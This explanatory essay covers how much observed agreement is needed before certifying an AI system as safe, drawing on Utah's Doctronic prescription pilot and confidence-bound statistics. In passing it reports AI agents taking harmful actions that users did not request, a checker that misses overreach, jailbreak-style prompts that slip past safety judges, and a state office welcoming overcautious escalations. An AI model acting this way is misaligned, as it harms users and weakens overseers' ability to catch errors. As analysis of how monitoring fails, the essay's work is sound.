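# How much observed agreement should be required before certifying a situation as safe

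## What does it mean to certify a situation as safe from observed agreement?

Organisations that hand decisions to an automated system usually begin by having people check its work. After some weeks or months, they have a record of how often the checkers agreed with the system, and someone has to decide whether the checking can stop. Certifying a situation as safe from observed agreement means deciding, based on that record, that it can. Manufacturers faced the same problem before AI, when they wanted to stop inspecting every item that left the line, and much of the statistics used to address it comes from factory inspection.

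### A prescription assistant in Utah

Utah is facing a decision of this kind. Since January 2026, an AI assistant from Doctronic has taken patients' requests to renew existing prescriptions. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. For now, a physician also reviews every renewal it recommends before the pharmacy receives it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a plan to relax this review in steps. Physicians review renewals beforehand for the first 250 patients, afterwards for the next 1,000, and then review only 5–10% of renewals each month. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first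 phase in August 2026.

Eventually, someone in the state government has to decide whether the physicians may stop reviewing the AI's output. The same decision is coming for other pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more that could end with AI systems providing care plans and medications without human review.

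The *situation* is the described class of cases in which the system would be free to act. Here it is 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of 191 listed drugs, with no controlled substances, no new prescriptions and no changes to a treatment plan. An approval covers every case that fits the description. Doctronic's list runs from melatonin and vitamin C to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so one approval would cover drugs for which a wrong renewal has very different consequences.

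A *trial* is one observed case, in a stated unit. Utah's phases count patients, while Doctronic's monthly reports count renewal requests. The company says that many patients return almost at once for a second or third prescription, so 250 patients may produce well over 250 requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example where the unit changes what one can conclude. Anthropic tested its language model Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts and counted four on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were bad. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the rate of bad responses, which is the rate that matters to users.

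The *reference* is the person, rule, model or recorded outcome used to judge a decision. In Utah it is the reviewing physician. A trial counts as an agreement when the system's decision matches the reference, and the *agreement rate* is the share of trials that are agreements.

Even with the terms settled, one record can yield several agreement rates. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the assistant recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the pilot's first five months, and the physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The assistant escalated the other 28% to a physician, who found the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest. Counting both kinds of decision, agreement comes to about 85%. Fierce Healthcare gives a figure of 97% for renewals that either a first or a second physician found appropriate.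 That figure is generous because the second physician reviewed cases in which the first had held back, which could only raise the rate. A second review of the cases the first physician had approved might have lowered it.

Doctronic's own proposal to the state reports an even higher rate of agreement. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although the top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care differs from renewing a blood-pressure pill, so the 99.2% can't replace a record of agreement on renewals.

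### What the reference can and cannot catch

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the state's AI office prepared for the medical licensing board, reports that physician reviewers agree with the assistant about as often as they agree with each other. This is decent evidence that the assistant's recommendations fall within the ordinary spread of medical opinion. But disagreement among physicians also limits what the agreement rate can measure, because a rare, serious error by the assistant would be counted along with many more ordinary differences of judgement.

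A reference can also be too easy to satisfy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but when a research vendor replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) caught it. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their own files. Even so, it is hard to treat the 97% as evidence that the commands are safe, because it may mostly reflect people approving requests without checking them.

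### Agreement, failure and harm

A *failure* is a trial with an unacceptable outcome, such as a renewal for a patient who has since started another medicine that reacts badly with the old one. Failures appear in the record as one of several kinds of disagreement, but a mistake that the physician also makes is recorded as agreement.

Most of Utah's disagreements look milder. In the 9% of recommended renewals where the first physician withheld approval, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Doctronic grades each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk. The grades range from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. The office had heard of no serious safety incident at that point. The company did the grading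 itself, on a small sample, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. Still, if the grades are roughly right, a 9% disagreement rate is compatible with very few failures, perhaps none.

The agreement rate, the failure rate and the harm per failure are easy to confuse and need separate treatment. Anyone with the record of past trials can compute the agreement rate. The *failure rate*, written p, is the true long-run share of failures in use, which nobody can observe. The record can only rule out some possible values of p, using confidence bounds. More trials do little to determine the harm per failure.

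Anthropic's severity scale for Claude Code shows how widely harm can vary within one product. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. Anthropic applied this scale to sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of grade 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for. The figure was 2.4% when an automated check replaced the user's approval. Neither figure is a failure rate in the sense used here, because both are percentages of flagged sessions and the page does not give the total number of sessions.

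### Exposure

*Exposure* is how often the system will act once it has its approval. Suppose the prescription assistant reached 99.9% agreement, far above anything in Utah's data on renewals, and then went on to handle a million of them. If the rate held, physicians would have disagreed with 1,000. How many of the 1,000 would hurt a patient is something one cannot get from the 99.9%, and the answer moves the total a great deal:

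| Renewals after approval | Disagreements at 99.9% agreement | Failures if 1 disagreement in 100 is harmful | Failures if 1 in 2 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Expected harm equals exposure times failure rate times average harm per failure. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a clinic that handles a thousand renewals a year would have one bad renewal a century on average, while a service that handles a million would have ten a year. So the same record might justify approval for the clinic but not for the service.

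Approval also reduces how many cases people review. If physicians sample 5–10% of renewals, as they would in Utah's third phase, they can expect to see at most one in ten failures, and by then the patient will probably have the drug.

### The two errors

Certification can go wrong in two ways. *False certification* is approving a situation whose true failure rate exceeds the tolerable one. The other mistake is needless delay, where the physicians keep reviewing a situation that was already safe enough. Factory inspectors call the equivalent risks consumer's risk and producer's risk, because the consumer bears the loss when a bad batch is accepted and the producer bears it when a good one is rejected.

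False certification and delayed certification rarely do equal harm. If Utah certifies falsely, some patients will keep taking medicines they should have stopped, and because the review has ended, it may be a long time before anyone notices. Delay is easier to undo, since the state can approve next month with a longer record, but it also does some harm. Doctronic's proposal cites estimates that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed cost the United States $100 billion to $300 billion a year, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting the prescription. Those figures cover the whole national problem, however. Patients in the pilot still get their renewals while approval is pending, so the delay means that they wait for a physician and use the physician's time.

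The state leans the same way on individual cases. TechTarget reports that its AI office described escalations physicians thought unnecessary as a sign of caution, writing that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The medical licensing board asked in April for the pilot to be suspended, and the Utah Department of Commerce refused. Its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gave the reason that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That reason is fair for the first phase, but it no longer applies once the state certifies the situation, when errors begin to have their full consequences.

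Kaur gives the example of a regulator for whom deploying an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This number is the loss ratio, L, and the higher it is, the more evidence the regulator should want. The ratio need not be high in every case. For example, if human reviewers stop about one dangerous command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, delaying approval of a better check preserves little safety.

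### The four choices in a certification rule

Any rule for certifying a situation as safe involves four choices, even if some are unstated. The first is the *tolerated failure rate*, p0, which is the highest failure rate at which the situation would still count as safe. The second is the confidence required. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is exactly p0 would be certified at most one time in twenty. The third and fourth are the number of trials and the number of failures allowed among them. The textbook chapter *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans* defines an inspector's plan by only these last two, as a sample size and a maximum number of defective items. An inspector can apply such a plan without knowing what protection it gives, but its designer must know.

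The number of trials needed depends on the tolerated failure rate, the confidence demanded, and how many failures the rule allows. If the rule allows no failures and demands 95% confidence, then by Kaur's figures a tolerated failure rate of 1% takes 299 independent trials, and a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. Allowing one or two failures makes the rule less likely to reject a good system because of bad luck, but it takes more trials to give the same protection. Evaluators also have to define a failure before they see the results, because anyone choosing afterwards between Utah's 91% and its 97% would be tempted to pick the more favourable figure.

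Utah's published documents settle one of the four, the number of trials, though even that is a little uncertain. The signed agreement provides for a review of every decision for the 1,000 patients of phase two, but Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample, which would leave about a tenth of the evidence. Agreement between physician and assistant is a benchmark in every phase, but it has no pass mark. The department's letter to the board requires "consistent safety" in phase one, also without a figure. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company may propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the regulating agency must approve them before anyone signs. They could have set a number at that point, but the published documents don't give one, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91% is a pass.

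Even if all 250 patients in the first phase went through without a failure, that would not settle very much. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would have no failures about 8% of the time, on Kaur's calculation for 250 independent trials, and a system that fails once in a thousand would have none 78% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on whether one failure in a thousand is tolerable for these drugs, and the state has not published an answer. The standards body ASTM puts that decision first for manufacturers who want to replace full inspection with sampling. They choose the kind of protection and the defect rate they can tolerate, then check past inspection results to see whether the product is good enough for sampling at all.

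## How can a high agreement rate hide dangerous cases?

An agreement rate counts every trial equally, whether it was a routine renewal or one that would have put the patient in hospital. When dangerous cases are rare, a system can get all of them wrong and still agree with the reference almost every time.

### A rubber stamp with 99.8% agreement

Suppose a checker has to sort 10,000 cases, 20 of them dangerous. Cases it passes go ahead, and cases it flags go to a person. A rubber stamp that marks everything "safe" agrees with the reference on 9,980 cases, or 99.8%, and misses all 20 dangerous ones. A more cautious checker catches 19 of the 20 but raises 100 false alarms, which brings its agreement down to 98.99%. It is far safer than the rubber stamp, and it has the lower agreement rate. Its results fit in a two-by-two table:

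| Cautious checker | Dangerous, per the reference | Safe, per the reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 100 | 119 |
| Passed | 1 | 9,880 | 9,881 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The cautious checker's agreement rate is the sum of the 19 and the 9,880, divided by the total number of cases. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous cases that a checker passes. It is 1 in 20, or 5%, for the cautious checker and 100% for the rubber stamp. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that a checker flags, which for the cautious checker is 100 in 9,980, or about 1%.

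If d is the share of cases that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

agreement = 1 − d·m − (1 − d)·f

When d is 0.002, going from perfect detection to none lowers agreement by only 0.2 percentage points. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% lowers it by about as much. So when danger is this rare, the agreement rate mostly measures false alarms. The cautious checker raises 100 false alarms and catches 19 dangerous cases. That is about five needless reviews for each dangerous case caught, a small burden if the danger is at all serious.

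Utah's figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. Physicians wanted about 26 of every 100 cases held back. The prescription assistant escalated about 19 of these and recommended renewal in the other six or seven, a miss rate of about 25% even though the agreement rate was 85%. Probably few of the 26 cases were dangerous, though, and the miss rate on the dangerous ones is still unknown.

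### Kappa and its substitutes

Researchers often correct agreement for chance, most commonly with Cohen's kappa. This statistic compares the observed agreement, A, with the agreement E that two raters would reach if each kept their own mix of answers but handed them out at random:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a and b are the shares of cases that each rater flags. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The rubber stamp flags nothing, so a = 0, and the reference flags 20 in 10,000, so b = 0.002. Then E = 0.998, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The same thing happened with real annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. Kappa was 0.000 on some subsets because one of the two annotators gave the same answer every time.

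Kappa exposes the rubber stamp, but it gives odd results for other checkers when one class is rare. The cautious checker gets a kappa of only 0.27. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces a widely used scale that labels this "fair", though the scale's inventors admitted that their labels were arbitrary. If half the cases were dangerous, a checker with the same miss rate and false-alarm rate would get 0.94. The difference comes from chance agreement, E. With 20 dangerous cases in 10,000, E is already 98.6%, which leaves only 1.4 percentage points for agreement above chance, and the false alarms use up most of them.

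Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe three evaluators who judged whether 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators answered "individuals" 53, 57 and 51 times and agreed 84% of the time, but their kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend always using another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which keeps kappa's formula but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases the raters flag. When flags are rare, this is close to zero, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. Another substitute, PABAK, appears in *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models. With two categories, PABAK equals 2A − 1, which only rescales the raw agreement A.

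These substitutes are reasonable for finding out whether annotators apply a rubric in the same way. They are a poor guide to safety, as one can see by adding a third checker that catches half the dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm:

| Checker | Dangerous cases missed | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 20 of 20 | 99.80% | 0.00 | 0.998 |
| Cautious: 100 false alarms | 1 of 20 | 98.99% | 0.27 | 0.990 |
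| Reluctant: no false alarms | 10 of 20 | 99.90% | 0.67 | 0.999 |

AC1 again ranks the rubber stamp above the cautious checker. Kappa ranks the reluctant checker well above both, and its score counts as "substantial" on the usual scale, although it misses half the dangerous cases. None of the three statistics gives a missed danger more weight than a false alarm.

### How much twenty dangerous cases can show

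Only the dangerous cases can be used to estimate the miss rate, and there are usually few of them. Suppose a checker catches all 20. If it really missed 14% of dangerous cases, it would still catch 20 in a row about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence its miss rate could be as high as about 14%. For the cautious checker, which missed one, the upper bound is about 22%. The 9,980 safe cases don't lower either bound. To lower the bound to 1%, a checker would have to catch 299 dangerous cases without a miss, and at two per thousand, finding that many would take about 150,000 unselected cases.

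Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports two error rates separately, which shows that agreement can rise while a check misses more of the actions it should block. The check stands in for the user's approval. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reconsiders what the filter blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full pipeline blocked only 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the assistant had overstepped what the user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full pipeline missed 17%. When the two sets are pooled, the second stage raises agreement from about 91.5% to 99.5%, even though it more than doubles the miss rate.

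The tradeoff may well be worth it, since people will switch off a check that constantly interrupts them. But 17% of 52 is about nine misses, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 28%. Anthropic also drew the 52 from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

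### Reviewers who miss what they rarely see

A miss rate is accurate only if the reference correctly identifies which cases were dangerous. Even experts can be unreliable at finding rare things when the stakes are high. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

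The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so this comparison can't prove that rarity was the cause. But laboratory experiments that varied how often a target appeared found much the same pattern. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

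As a system improves, its failures become rarer, and its reviewers probably get worse at spotting them. Both changes raise the agreement rate, because missed failures count as agreements. Certifiers can't tell from the record alone how much of a rise comes from each.

Errors in the reference can also make the better of two checkers look worse. Suppose a reviewer with a 30% miss rate supplies the reference for the 10,000 cases and recognises only 14 of the 20 dangerous ones. A checker that flags only those 14 gets a perfect score, even though it missed six dangerous cases. A checker that flags all 20 scores lower because it appears to have raised six false alarms.

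Habit makes the problem worse. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. A reviewer may be less reliable at the end of a long shift than at the start.

An evaluator can measure how often reviewers miss dangerous cases by inserting known ones without warning. Evans and colleagues suggest doing this routinely as a quality check. The evaluator can then use the miss rate to correct the bound on the system's failures. Lowering the miss rate is harder, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as difficult to mitigate.

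### Language models as judges

Developers who can't afford to have people read every output often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the output of another system. Several recent studies report its misses and false alarms separately. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, had seven safety judges grade about 35,000 replies to Chinese prompts that the researchers had disguised to get past safeguards. About a fifth of the replies were unsafe. Three of the judges had nearly the same accuracy, which here is the agreement rate with the reference labels:

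| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe replies missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp, for comparison | 79.9% | 100% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 82.1% | 76.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.1% | 56.9% | 8.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 82.7% | 36.5% | 12.4% |

WildGuard misses more than twice as many unsafe replies as YuFeng-XGuard, but their accuracy differs by less than one point. In ordinary use, where far fewer than one in five replies are unsafe, their accuracy would be even closer, and WildGuard might well score higher because it raises fewer false alarms.

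Agents are harder to judge because they act on a computer as well as write text. In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on seven language models through 356 tasks in a sealed test environment. A script for each task checked the final state of the environment for harm, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. A model judge, GPT-4.1, read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions. In 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the agent's model, the judge rated a run safe when the script had found actual harm. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this the disagreement rate. It counts only errors in the lenient direction, so it can't show that the judge was lenient on balance. For most of the models, the judge rated more runs unsafe than the scripts did, partly because it also counted harmful attempts that failed.

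The comparison with human experts is better evidence of leniency. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 100 runs by one of the agents and rated 71.7% of them unsafe. GPT-4.1 rated 35.9% unsafe, so even if the experts agreed with all of those ratings, it missed about half of the runs they considered unsafe. It often missed danger that the agent never put into words, such as when an agent carried out a harmful request without first agreeing to it. It also treated error messages as a sign that the agent had never reached the dangerous part of the task.

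Model judges can also overstate risk. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that take spoken input, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had passed 3 of the 186 unsafe replies and flagged 43 harmless ones, mostly refusals that explained why the request was dangerous. *SARSteer* gives the false-negative rate as 3 in 500, but only the 186 unsafe replies could produce false negatives, so the rate is 1.6%. That is still low, and the errors suggest that this judge overstates risk. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which covers conversations with AI companions, found false-alarm rates on harmless conversations from 3% to 90%, depending on the model doing the judging. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with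 explicit harm such as violence. So nobody should assume which way a judge errs, or that a result for one kind of case applies to another.

Errors that the judge shares with the system it judges are the most worrying, because they look like agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade each other's answers and checked the grades against the correct answers. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own developer or family.

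Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten model judges were so correlated that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so a rule requiring unanimity would have certified those items. If the judges' errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole set.

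Yang and colleagues found that all seven of their judges missed most of the unsafe replies to prompts asking for lines whose first characters spelled out a harmful phrase. The best judge caught 14% of these replies and the worst caught under 1%. These prompts were also among the most effective at getting unsafe replies. The researchers could detect the failure only because their reference labels didn't come from the seven judges. But those labels came largely from other language models, with experts checking samples, so a failure that those models shared with the judges could have gone unnoticed. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples. If a judge will be used to certify safety, that set should include dangerous examples.

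### What guaranteed agreement guarantees

A judge can also be allowed to decline cases in which it has low confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Its judges are models that compare two pieces of text and predict which one people would prefer. To score its confidence in a verdict, the model imitates several human annotators, and the score reflects how much the imitations agree. If the score is above a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, it gets no verdict.

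To set the threshold, Jung and colleagues take a few hundred cases that people have labelled. They start with a very strict threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with the human label on the cases it would answer, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. Then they lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds α, the disagreement rate they are willing to accept. Suppose α is 10%, and at some threshold the judge answers 200 cases and disagrees with people on 16. The observed rate is 8%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 11%, so that threshold is too loose.

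The result is a guarantee that the judge agrees with people on at least 1 − α of the cases it answers. This guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, because the labelled sample might be unrepresentative by chance. It also assumes that later cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, although it still held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on the output of some chatbots and tested on others.

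The margin for chance matters a good deal. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement and δ at 10%, the calibrated method met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and answered 63% of cases. When the researchers chose the threshold from GPT-4's observed disagreement rate, with no margin, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of the splits.

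This is a sound way to control average agreement, which may be enough for comparing chatbots. But it doesn't limit harm, because the guarantee allows a share α of the answers to be wrong, no matter which ones. If the rubber stamp were always confident, it would easily meet a 95% agreement target on the 10,000 cases while getting every dangerous case wrong. The method also guarantees only agreement with humans, so it doesn't cover any danger that the human labellers overlook.

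One could instead apply the same procedure to the miss rate, by calibrating only on dangerous cases and counting a miss whenever the judge confidently calls one safe. But dangerous cases are hard to find when they are rare. Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled examples in their main experiments. If two cases in a thousand were dangerous, a random sample of 500 would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

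## What failure rate can a test record rule out?

A clean record from the 250 patients in Utah's first phase would be compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred. It would almost rule out a rate of one in ten, because a system with that rate would almost certainly have failed at least once. A short calculation gives the cut-off between these rates above which a clean record is too unlikely to be believable.

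The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure, that the trials resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and that the trials are independent. Related trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one trial goes by without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

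(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper confidence bound. At any higher failure rate, a clean record of n trials would occur less than one time in twenty. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 250 patients without a failure, the bound is 1.2%. If the 1,000 patients in Utah's second phase also had no failures, the bound for all 1,250 would be 0.24%.

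The rule became well known through medicine. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits the 1983 paper's example of a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covered 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction.

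This result does not show that the new agent is safer. With no reactions in 167 patients, the 95% upper bound on its reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known rate for the old agent. The old agent would have had about a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients. To show at 95% confidence that the new agent was no worse, the researchers would have needed about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

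Some surgeons made the same mistake during the boom in keyhole surgery, when they reported series of operations with no deaths or no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. Engineers make the mistake too. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, responded to a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported one failing.

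For short records, the exact formula is better than 3/n. Winkler and colleagues' article drew letters from Browne and Eddings (2002). Browne's letter noted that 3/n overstates the bound by 7.8% at 20 trials and by 20% or more below nine, and suggested 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact value from three trials upwards. The letter gave the exact formula with 0.95 in place of 0.05, an error that the reply corrected. For the contrast agent, that error would lower the bound from 1.8% to 0.03%, and the test record would seem to prove that the new agent is safer than the old one.

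Other confidence levels only change the number on top:

| Confidence | Upper bound for a clean record | Clean trials needed to rule out a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30/n | 230 |
| 95% | 3.00/n | 299 |
| 99% | 4.61/n | 459 |
| 99.9% | 6.91/n | 688 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only a little over twice as many trials, while cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as many.

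### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Statistical software often gives an upper bound of 3.69/n on the failure rate after n tests with no failures, and labels it 95%. The software is reporting a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so only the error at the upper end remains. The "95%" interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Breitung and Maes also object that the interval is wider than its label implies.

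A safety claim needs only the upper bound on the failure rate, because a very low rate is no reason to withhold approval. Using a two-sided interval by mistake does little harm, since it raises the number of trials without a failure needed to rule out a 1% failure rate from 299 to 368. But anyone comparing two test reports should check that both used the same kind of bound. The lower bound is useful for showing that a system is unsafe, for example to withdraw an approval.

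### Records with some failures

Most long records contain a failure or two, and the same reasoning covers them. For a record with k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures drops to 5%:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to place j failures among n trials, so each term is the chance of exactly j failures. With k = 0, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which gives the formula for a clean record. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call the result the exact or *Clopper-Pearson* bound. When k is above zero, one can't rearrange the equation to get p, but a spreadsheet can find it with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

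When trials are many and failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation. The bound is then about 3.00/n for no failures, 4.74/n for one, 6.30/n for two and 7.75/n for three. If the Utah physicians found one failure among their 250 patients, the bound would rise from 1.2% to 1.9%.

The bound also gives the simplest answer to the question of how much agreement is enough. Suppose that the tolerated failure rate is 1%, that the confidence required is 95%, and that every disagreement counts as a failure. Then these records are just good enough:

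| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Lowest agreement that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 100% |
| 1 | 473 | 99.79% |
| 2 | 628 | 99.68% |
| 3 | 773 | 99.61% |

A tolerated failure rate of 0.1% requires about ten times as many trials as a rate of 1%. At the 1% rate, the required agreement falls as the record grows but stays above 99%. A record of 10,000 trials, for example, can include about 83 failures, which is 99.17% agreement. In practice many disagreements are harmless, as most of Utah's seem to be. In that case, the number to compare with the table is the count of failures, however low the agreement rate is.

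In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set up the same test for AI models. An evaluator tries n times to get a model to do something dangerous and succeeds k times. A certifier would count each of these successes as a failure. The evaluator then checks whether k is low enough to conclude that the true success rate is below a threshold p0.

An agreement rate of 99% can mean quite different things, depending on how many trials are behind it:

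| Trials | Failures | Agreement | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 3 | 99% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 1.2% |

None of the three records shows that the failure rate is below 1%. No record with exactly 99% agreement could, because the best estimate of the failure rate is then 1%. The smallest record can't rule out even a 4% failure rate. So a certification rule that requires "at least 99% agreement" without specifying the number of trials offers very little protection.

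### How often a good system fails the test

An evaluator who wants to save money will choose the plan that allows no failures. Accendo Reliability, a training site for reliability engineers, notes that for any given standard this is always the smallest test. The drawback is that it rejects many systems that are well within the standard. The table gives the chance of passing for three plans, all designed to rule out a failure rate of 1%:

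| True failure rate | 0 failures in 299 trials | Up to 3 in 773 | Up to 17 in 2,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% | 90% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three plans give the same protection against a system that fails 1% of the time, but they differ in how often they pass better systems. Under the 299-trial plan, a system that fails once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the 1% limit, passes only about three-quarters of the time. A system that fails once in 200 trials, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would have to fail only about once in 5,800 trials.

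Whether the longer test is worth the money depends on how good the system probably is. If the developer has good reason to expect a failure rate near 0.01%, the system will pass the short plan 97% of the time, and there is little point in paying for more trials. If the expected rate is 0.5%, the system will probably fail the short plan, so running its 299 trials is mostly a waste.

A developer whose system fails once in 299 trials may be tempted to extend the test to 473 trials and hope for no second failure. With that second chance, a system with a true failure rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer instead starts over and makes ten separate attempts at the 299-trial plan, the same system has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. To keep the chance at 5%, the evaluator has to fix the plan in advance and count every attempt.

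### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long made this trade-off through *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch based on a sample. A plan's *operating characteristic curve* gives the chance of acceptance at each possible defect rate, and each column of the table above gives three points on such a curve. The US federal regulation *7 CFR Part 43* defines the term. Inspectors who want to allow a second sample include it in the plan from the start. Montgomery's *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes* covers both these double-sampling plans and single-sampling plans.

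Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* gives an example of a plan that samples 52 items and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. A batch with 1.5% defective items passes about 95% of the time, and a batch with 10% passes about 10% of the time. The outcome is less certain between those rates, and a batch with 5% defective items passes about half the time.

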